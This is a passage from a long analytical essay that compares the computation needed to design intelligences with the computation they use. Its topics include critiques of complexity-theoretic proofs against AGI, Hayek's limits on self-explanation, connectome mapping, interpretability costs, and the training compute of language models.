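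They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. In their view, building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help. If modeling each capacity and combining the models were both tractable, modeling the whole mind would be too, and the theorem rules that out.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. Step 3 runs M on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those data,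 just as a child who can colour maps of real countries might fail on a map made from a schedule.

The proof works if M has to succeed on every such distribution, but step 3 fails if M has to succeed only on human behaviour. The appendix to the original paper requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". That makes AI-by-Learning the problem of learning every efficiently sampled pattern, which nobody needs to solve to build a human-like AI.

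Researchers already knew that no method can learn everything. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains, Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptography provides examples of functions that can't be learned efficiently. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute, but without its secret key no polynomial-time method can distinguish its outputs from random ones, so no such method can learn to predict them.

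Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are their labels, so the proof would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that it is intractable to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial to learn.

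The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst case is. Satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, is NP-complete in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables. Human behaviour is a special case too, because it is very far from an arbitrary distribution. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people writing in English mostly produce grammatical sentences.

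Learning methods can exploit such structure because they have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, are biased toward the kinds of patterns found in natural images, and this bias would be useless on arbitrary data. Häggström similarly objected to Dembski that a result about all conceivable fitness surfaces needn't hold for the ones that physics produces.

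One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out the secret key, the learner can't succeed, but this isn't an interesting failure. The formal problem also sets a low bar, so a program that failed on every encrypted message could still do far better than chance overall, because encryption by hand is a tiny share of what people do.

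Van Rooij and colleagues argued that because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy points out that they made the task easier in some ways, such as by removing errors from the data, but may have made it harder by letting D be almost anything, so no lower bound follows. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Proving that it is or isn't would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

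### The authors' position since then

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and the original paper emphasise the requirement that a computer be able to sample from D in polynomial time. He replies that this restriction excludes very little. It allows distributions in which most strings are ungrammatical, and others in which a cryptographic function generates every behaviour.

Van Rooij and Baggio had earlier written, in *Theory Before the Test* (2021), that when a theory of a mental capacity turns out to be intractable, it may simply have too few constraints. Their example is an animal choosing where to forage. The general problem is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal considers at most five sites, or if every site has enough food. By the same reasoning, the Ingenia theorem would be a sign that D needs more constraints.

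In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the original conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without addressing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that engineers make AI systems in hours, months or years, not in millennia or eons, so these systems can't realistically have people's general abilities. They also expect the sun to die before machine learning produces human-level AI. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

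These claims about time would not follow even if D were the distribution of human behaviour. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and it gives no number of steps for any particular n. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) describes this as an immediate objection to applying complexity theory to minds, since all real minds and computers are finite. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations but say that realistic ones are too large. To support that, they would need to know how fast the number of steps grows with n and how large n is for a person, and the proof doesn't establish either.

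### Whether evolution would be impossible too

Evolution produced human minds, so anyone who argues that no feasible process can produce them has to explain how evolution did. Strictly, the Ingenia theorem doesn't apply to evolution, which had no examples of human behaviour to learn from. But Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, had already considered evolution separately and concluded that computational limits apply to it too. Mutation and selection are a randomised search, and on standard assumptions randomness doesn't make intractable problems tractable. Adding cultural evolution doesn't change this.

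The argument starts from the difficulty of choosing good actions. A mind that always picked the action with the highest expected value would face an intractable problem every time it made a decision. Several theories avoid this by supposing that evolution gave the mind shortcuts. In one theory, the mind is a toolbox of simple rules of thumb. In another, it is a large set of specialised modules, each using only a little of the available information. In a third, the mind balances the quality of its decisions against the resources needed to make them.

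Rich and colleagues then formalise the problem that evolution would have to solve. Given a set of situations, the possible actions and a measure of how good each action is in each situation, evolution must find a mind of the required type that chooses well enough on average. They prove that this is NP-hard for all three types. Finding a mind that always picks the best action, however, is tractable, because a short, fixed program can try every option and keep the best, although running that program is intractable.

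This gives the computation version some theoretical support. A mind that takes little computation to run may take a lot to find, and vice versa. The search may take a lot of computation only in the worst case, though. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be somehow "friendly" to cognition, and perhaps to evolution, in that it tends to present solvable problems. This is close to Guerzhoy's point about human behaviour. Engineers work in the same world, so they may not face the worst case either.

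Suppose that finding a program to handle situations of n bits took 2^n operations. The 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimates for all of evolution would then have run out at about n = 136, which is enough to encode 17 characters of text. People can handle situations that take far longer to describe, so the computation needed to find the human brain can't have grown as 2^n.

Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if physical processes produced people, and producing them is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or humanity was an exponentially unlikely accident. An observation selection effect could explain why we see such an accident, as in the online essay that attributed human intelligence to luck, but Guerzhoy thinks it more sensible to doubt P ≠ NP. His reply to van Rooij and colleagues already contains a less drastic explanation, which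 is that the general problem of producing minds may be intractable while the particular case that evolution faced was not.

### Human-like behaviour and human-level ability

As of late 2026, language models provide direct evidence about how learnable human behaviour is. They learn mainly from text that people wrote, by predicting what comes next. If 100 of 100,000 possible next words or word fragments were plausible, random choice would succeed once in a thousand attempts. Models that can hold a long conversation do much better than this, so they meet the formal problem's standard for written language, at least at the lengths people ordinarily write.

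Van Rooij and colleagues expect this kind of apparent success and say that such systems will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. But even a very good imitation can be wrong in exponentially many situations. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are 2^1,000 possible situations, and a program that got 2^990 of them wrong would fail in fewer than one in a thousand if all were equally likely. The formal problem weights situations by how often they occur, so errors in rare ones count for even less.

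They also predict that careful tests will reveal differences between AI systems and people. This is probably right, but it is poor evidence for the theorem, because anyone who thinks that learning from data produces an imperfect copy would predict the same.

Most forecasts of AI are about what it will be able to do, not how closely it will resemble people. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, but the set B_s contains only behaviours that people might show. A machine that answered a mathematical question correctly, but in a way no person would have, would therefore fail under the formal problem's definition. AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, would score badly as an imitation of a human player precisely where its moves are better than a human's. Even a valid proof that imitation is intractable would not rule out machines gaining ability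 without imitating people.

AI systems now write professional software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the good consequences that P = NP would have. This is possible even though the P versus NP question remains open, because useful problems are often much easier than the worst case.

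Van Rooij and colleagues also wanted to stop psychologists from treating AI systems as explanations of the human mind. They have an argument for this that doesn't depend on the theorem. There are many ways to sort a list, and all of them give the same result, so you can't tell from the output alone which one a computer used. Similarly, a program could reproduce a person's behaviour without working the way the person's brain does.

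## Reverse-engineering brains, chips and neural networks

Reverse engineers start with a finished system to examine, so they don't need to search for one. But people have long doubted whether a mind can understand anything as complicated as itself. If it can't, engineers who hope to learn from the brain will fail however much computation they have.

### Hayek's argument that a brain cannot explain itself

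Hayek argued for this doubt in detail in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought the brain works by classifying things. To see something as red and round is to put it in two classes, and to explain an event is to build a model of it from elements the brain has already classified. Any limit on classification would therefore also limit explanation.

Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to. An apparatus that sorts such objects has to respond differently to every possible combination of classes. Ten yes-or-no properties give 2^10 combinations, so the apparatus needs 1,024 different responses. One of his examples is a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. About 500 million different pairs of numbers add up to that figure, and nearly as many add up to the figure below it, so the machine can do far more different sums than it can show numbers.

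He concluded that a classifying apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, a brain could never fully explain itself or an equally complex brain, though a more complex brain might explain ours.

Hayek's comparison is flawed because he counted the object's properties but the apparatus's possible responses. Ten detectors, one for each property, can together produce all 1,024 responses, so the apparatus needs no more parts than the object has properties. A second set of ten detectors, wired to the first, could register every state of the first set, although both sets are equally complex.

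Hayek could answer that an explanation has to cover what each part would do in many other situations, not just its present state. That is a bigger task, but an investigator who knows how the parts behave can work through the situations one at a time. A computer with a large enough disk can simulate another computer of the same model this way, though more slowly than the original runs.

Hayek thought science could explain the principle on which the brain works, and he offered his own book as such an explanation. He thought only the full detail could not be explained. Similarly, people who know how clockwork works can explain why the hands turn at a constant speed, but not where they will be at a particular moment. Physicists may know exactly how waves form and travel, yet never be able to predict the shape of one wave at one spot in the ocean.

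Hayek also conceded that people who knew the principle might be able to build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose makers know that its answers will follow the rules built into it but don't know the answers in advance. Even if Hayek was right about explanation, his argument gives no reason to think that people can't build a mind as complex as their own.

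### The saying attributed to Emerson Pugh

A popular saying expresses the same doubt: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". In *Modern Adage*, O'Toole (2016) found no printed example earlier than a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. In 1980 other writers credited the biologist Lyall Watson.

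The saying works as an argument only if understanding a brain always takes more intelligence than that brain provides. As with Kelly's frog, there may be a minimum intelligence needed, but the saying gives no reason to think that this minimum keeps rising as brains become more intelligent.

Hayek also argued that a complete model of the world would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another model, and so on forever. But von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids the same regress, and his method works for a program that prints its own complete text. Such a program doesn't understand anything, so it shows only that complete self-description is possible.

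Descriptions can also be much shorter than what they describe. An engineer can understand a computer chip without keeping every transistor in mind, by learning how an adder (the circuit that adds two numbers) works and then treating each adder as a single part.

Some of the brain's detail may not compress like this, and one person could not examine all of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) roughly estimates that the human brain has 170 trillion synapses. Someone who looked at one synapse every second for a billion seconds would see one in 170,000 of them.

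Hayek was therefore right about a person working alone, but brain research is done by many people with instruments and computers. The same estimates put the information in the brain's wiring at a few petabytes, which would fit on a few hundred hard disks. Hayek's own social theory supports this reply, because according to *Hayek* (Marsh, 2010), he thought that culture and society let people benefit from far more knowledge than any one mind can hold.

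### Copying, the principle and the detail

Hayek's discussion involves three distinct tasks. The first is to copy a system without understanding it, by recording its parts and connections and applying a rule for how each part behaves. The second is to understand the principle on which the system works, which may take one good idea and little data. The third is to understand every detail, which means being able to say what each part contributes to everything the system does.

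These tasks can require very different amounts of work, and an engineer doesn't need to do all of them. A copy is enough for someone who just wants another working system, while the principle may be enough to build a different system with the same abilities. Hayek's limit applies only to the third task.

### Neuroscience methods on a simple chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers already understood completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A small team had designed it in a few years.

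Another group had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The group's simulation of the chip could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as if they were three behaviours of an animal and recorded what every transistor did.

In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and another 200 were each necessary for two. A further 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

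The other methods found patterns too, but the patterns explained little.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the picture | A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined had no direct role in setting it |
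| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some real influences between regions | The method also missed real influences |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | This doesn't explain how the chip processes information |

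None of the methods revealed the hierarchy that a student of electrical engineering would use to explain the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Adders and similar circuits do this work, and they consist of simpler circuits made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording point out several limits of their test. Nobody was playing the games, and the chip was recorded only while it started them up. Researchers would have learned more from experiments that isolated a single operation, or from a theory that gave them reason to look for adders. Brains also differ from processors in many ways. Still, the chip should have been the easier case, because it has far fewer parts and the researchers could observe and disable any of them.

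The human brain is vastly more complex than this chip, so if these methods fail on the chip, it can't be because the investigator is too simple. Even with complete data, the methods lacked a way to work out how the chip works from the activity of its parts.

A simulation had already copied the chip using only its wiring diagram and a rule for how a transistor behaves. But it ran at 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the original chip's speed. Programmers who know what each instruction does can leave out the transistors and write an emulator that needs far less computation, so it runs the same games at full speed on an ordinary computer.

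### Maps of brains

To map a brain, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons or cutting one in half. Neuroscientists call the resulting wiring diagram a connectome.

The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal to have its whole nervous system mapped, in 1986. The biologist Gerry Rubin recalls in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team bought a computer to map it, but realised after about two years that the computer was nowhere near powerful enough. They instead traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints, and the project took 15 years.

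A map of an adult female fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected it, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In 2025 another project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. Software has detected the synapses, but people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons.

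| | Worm | Adult fly | Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 139,255 | 120,000 | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 5,000 | 50 million | 523 million | 170 trillion |
| Images | 4 to 12 terabytes | Under 200 terabytes | 2 petabytes | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes |
| Human labour | 15 years for a small team | 23 to 35 worker-years | 2,400 worker-years | 150 million worker-years |
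| Operations per second to run simple neuron models | 10^8 to 10^9 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^17 to 10^18 |

The image sizes assume two bytes for every cube of tissue ten nanometres wide. The labour figures for the fly and the mouse use correction times from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), which gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and at least 40 hours for a mouse neuron. The human figure assumes 3.5 hours per neuron, the time experts spent on a sample of human cortex. The mouse and human figures show how much work it would take to correct every neuron by hand, which nobody plans to do.

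Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026 (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), and more than 300 million connections, according to IBTimes Australia. That is six times as many connections as in the female fly's map, with only a fifth more neurons, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two projects counted connections.

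Correcting the map of the female fly's brain took around 58,000 hours, by Schons's figures. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, that comes to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If each fly neuron does as much computation as a human one, about 10^4 FLOP/s, the fly's brain performs 7 × 10^15 FLOP in a two-month life. On these assumptions, the people correcting the map used about 30 million times as much computation as the fly uses in its lifetime.

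On this count, the computation version of the claim easily holds for copying a fly's wiring. But the ratio is so large because it counts the entire brains of the people who followed lines through pictures. Software is taking over that work. In 2025 Google released a program, PATHFINDER, which Schons says reduces human correction about 80-fold. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the tools, it isn't a lower bound on the computation required.

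### From a map to a working brain

Forty years after the worm's nervous system was mapped, nobody has emulated the worm faithfully. The best current model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawling, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm, so Hayek's limit can't explain the failure.

The main obstacle is missing data. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is or how it changes with experience. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. No one has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once.

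Models of the fly depend on similar guesses. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, only the connections and the number of contacts came directly from the map. Software predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and Shiu's team gave all neurons the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for every cell.

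Even so, when the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part. Tests on living flies confirmed only some of these predictions. Most of the model brain was silent during the feeding test, Schons notes, and the model doesn't fly, learn or court.

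In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body that walks, grooms and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company published code for the brain, which is based on Shiu's model, but not for the new part, the link to the body. Without that code it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineers' additions.

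In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Computers can already run a network of this size, but nobody has the data to make it behave like a person.

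### What a human brain would cost to copy

A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human correction another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, mainly because of automatic correction and expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. They can then stain the tissue to see which molecules are present.

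Schons multiplies the mouse costs by about a thousand to estimate that a first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion at current equipment prices. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also estimates about $100 billion for scanning a human brain with electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion with an optimised form of expansion microscopy. Nobody has yet built equipment that combines the required speed and resolution.

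A working emulation of a human brain needs more than a scan. Schons optimistically estimates that one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, but he says it could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. It would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) likewise predicts the first fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades, but it isn't an independent forecast because it draws on the report that Schons led.

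Running such a copy would also take a lot of computation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a fairly detailed emulation would need 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 if the program skips idle synapses and uses less precise arithmetic. Even the lowest of these figures is 300 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that may be enough to match the brain's performance. As with the chip, someone who copies a system without understanding it has to reproduce every part that might matter.

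These resource requirements affect when human-level AI arrives only if engineers need to copy a brain to build it. By the same estimates, that is unlikely, and AI will probably reach human level before anyone copies a brain.

### The compute spent on interpreting language models

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial neural network and record all its activity, so missing data is not a problem. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what happens inside these networks, and the compute it uses can be compared directly with the compute used to train them.

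One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the activity inside a larger one. In Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, the activity passed from one layer to the next is a list of 2,304 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). An autoencoder learns to rebuild this list by adding a few patterns, called features, from a collection of 16,000 to a million. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

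Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 of these autoencoders, with over 30 million features in total. The autoencoders covered every layer of Gemma 2's 2B and 9B versions and a few layers of the 27B version. The work took over 20 percent as much compute as training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and required storing about 20 petabytes of model activity.

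Gemma Scope used at least 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. To compare this with Gemma 2's own training, we can use the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text.

| Gemma 2 models compared | Training compute (FLOP) | Gemma Scope's compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2B and 9B | 4.7 × 10^23 | 13 percent |
| 2B, 9B and 27B | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 percent |

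The first row is the fairer comparison because the project covered only those two models throughout. That row leaves out the larger model whose outputs they were trained on, so the true share is somewhat lower.

Measuring how much of the models this explained is much harder. Lieberum and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's version and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions suffered less when the autoencoder could use more features at once, but more features also make an explanation harder to follow. They note that researchers have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. Even a perfect reconstruction would only divide the activity into parts, and someone would still have to work out what each feature means and how the features interact. The 13 percent therefore produced a very large list of candidate parts, many of which probably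 overlap, but did not explain 13 percent, or any other known share, of the model.

Later researchers can reuse that list. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used Gemma Scope's autoencoders to look for planning inside Gemma 2 2B, and all its experiments took 250 GPU-hours. At the chips' top speed, that is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the model's training compute. Answering a narrow question about a network can therefore take very little computation once someone has built the tools.

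The tools may also need less computation in future. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the part of the autoencoder that stores the features trained on about 50 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope's. A preparatory step used 500 million tokens, which reduces the total saving.

Understanding every detail of a language model could take more computation than training it, though nobody knows how much. But Google's engineers built Gemma 2 without that understanding. They knew the network's design and the training procedure, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek called an "explanation of the principle".

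## What it costs to train and to run a language model

Estimates of the computation needed to create a brain, and of the computation the brain itself does, both rest on a guess about how much a neuron computes. We can test the question more directly with language models, because engineers know how many parameters a model has and how much text it was trained on. From these two numbers, we can estimate the computation needed to train the model and to run it.

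### Two rules of thumb

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all its computation is multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding the results. Reading or producing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters.

Training takes more, because the training program also has to adjust the parameters. The model first predicts the next token, which takes 2N FLOP. The program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and works backwards through the network's layers. In each layer it calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and how much the layer's inputs did, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about 2N FLOP over the whole network. The total is 6N per token, so for a training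 text of D tokens

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Dividing this by 2N gives 3D. A training run on D tokens therefore takes as much computation as producing 3D tokens.

Take a model with 10^11 parameters and a training text of 10^13 tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Producing one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP.
- Use catches up with training after 3 × 10^13 tokens.

Both rules are approximations that leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which becomes significant in very long texts. Many leading models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N should count only the parameters in use.

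### How much use equals a training run

In this example, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, about as much computation as a brain does in two seconds if it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. Training the model took as much computation as three billion such conversations. If a billion people each had the model read or write 1,000 tokens a day, running it would take as much computation in a month as training it did.

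One copy of the model running for 10^9 seconds (about thirty years), the lifetime used for brains and game programs, produces 10^11 tokens at 100 tokens a second. This takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so training took 300 times as much computation. The model trained on 100 times as many tokens as the copy produces, and learning from a token takes three times as much computation as producing one.

So training a language model takes more computation than a single copy uses, by a factor of 300, compared with 10^17 for evolution. This no longer holds for the model's total use if enough copies run. With 100,000 copies running at the same speed, their combined computation exceeds that of training in about five weeks.

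Figures for a whole company show a similar balance. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run models for around a billion users and about half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to research.

### Training compute in 2026

Leading models learn to predict text in pretraining, then learn to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant through reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a test scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful ones more likely. Producing an attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token and learning from it another 6N.

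This second stage can greatly change a model's ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, and by their scores on an index of abilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

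Companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

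Only Anthropic knows the real numbers for its Opus 4 models, but Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, guessed that they use about 450 billion parameters per token and trained on about 60 tokens for each of those parameters. Those guesses imply 2.7 × 10^13 training tokens and, by the first rule, 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, which fits McCandlish's statement.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that training its Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that this is roughly in line with the long-term trend.

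### Experiments and failed runs

Design cost also includes the runs that never became products. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on the final training of released models with their total R&D spending on computing. Final training accounted for less than half of the total. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

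| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

On these figures, the whole research effort cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The estimates for the two Chinese companies are rough. Nearly 40 percent of the estimate for MiniMax's final-run spending comes from a guess about one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

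We can estimate OpenAI's research computing in FLOP from the number of chips it used. According to Epoch AI, the company's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, averaging about a million. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the chips ran at 30 percent of that speed, they performed about 10^28 FLOP in 2025, and research used half of that, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

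Epoch AI also estimated the computing capacity of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Together with OpenAI, they had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, this capacity would perform 6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, including all the computation the companies do for their users.

| What the figure covers | FLOP | Human lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
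|---|---|---|
| The example model | 6 × 10^24 | 6 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026, each | Under 10^26 | Under 100 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Claude Mythos, by Greenblatt's speculation | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI's research in 2025 | 5 × 10^27 | 5,000 |
| All computing by five companies for a year | 6 × 10^28 | 60,000 |
| Cotra's evolution estimate | 10^41 | 10^17 |

Evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's training. The five companies would need over a trillion years at their 2025 capacity to match evolution's total. On a logarithmic scale, the computation used to train the largest models is much closer to that of a single human lifetime than to that of evolution. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and most of the 2026 Claude models took less computation than that to train.

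### What this computation has bought

By late 2026, AI systems can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model in the table. METR could hardly measure anything longer without new tasks, and Anthropic has since released more capable models.

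In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six language models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff, according to a summary in *Our latest work*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of abilities, so doing well on benchmarks doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job.

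Language models also need far more text than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for thirty years takes in about 330 million words, or about 440 million tokens. The example model was trained on more than 20,000 times as much.

The table shows what it took to build systems that do much of the intellectual work people once thought required a human-level mind. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do everything a person can, so we don't have figures for designing one.

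### Charging for the text

People wrote most of the text that these models learn from. A defender of the computation version can say that evolution produced the writers' brains, thousands of years of culture produced their knowledge, and a training run merely collects the results. If so, the 6 × 10^24 FLOP used in training is only the last part of a much larger amount of computation that went into creating the model.

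The example model's training text takes up roughly 40 terabytes, at four bytes per token, and its parameters take up 200 gigabytes, at two bytes each. The design process therefore used about 200 times as much raw data as the finished model contains, which easily satisfies the information version of the claim that creating an intelligence takes more resources than the intelligence has. Nobody has trained a comparable model in a world without writing, so we don't know how much computation that would take.

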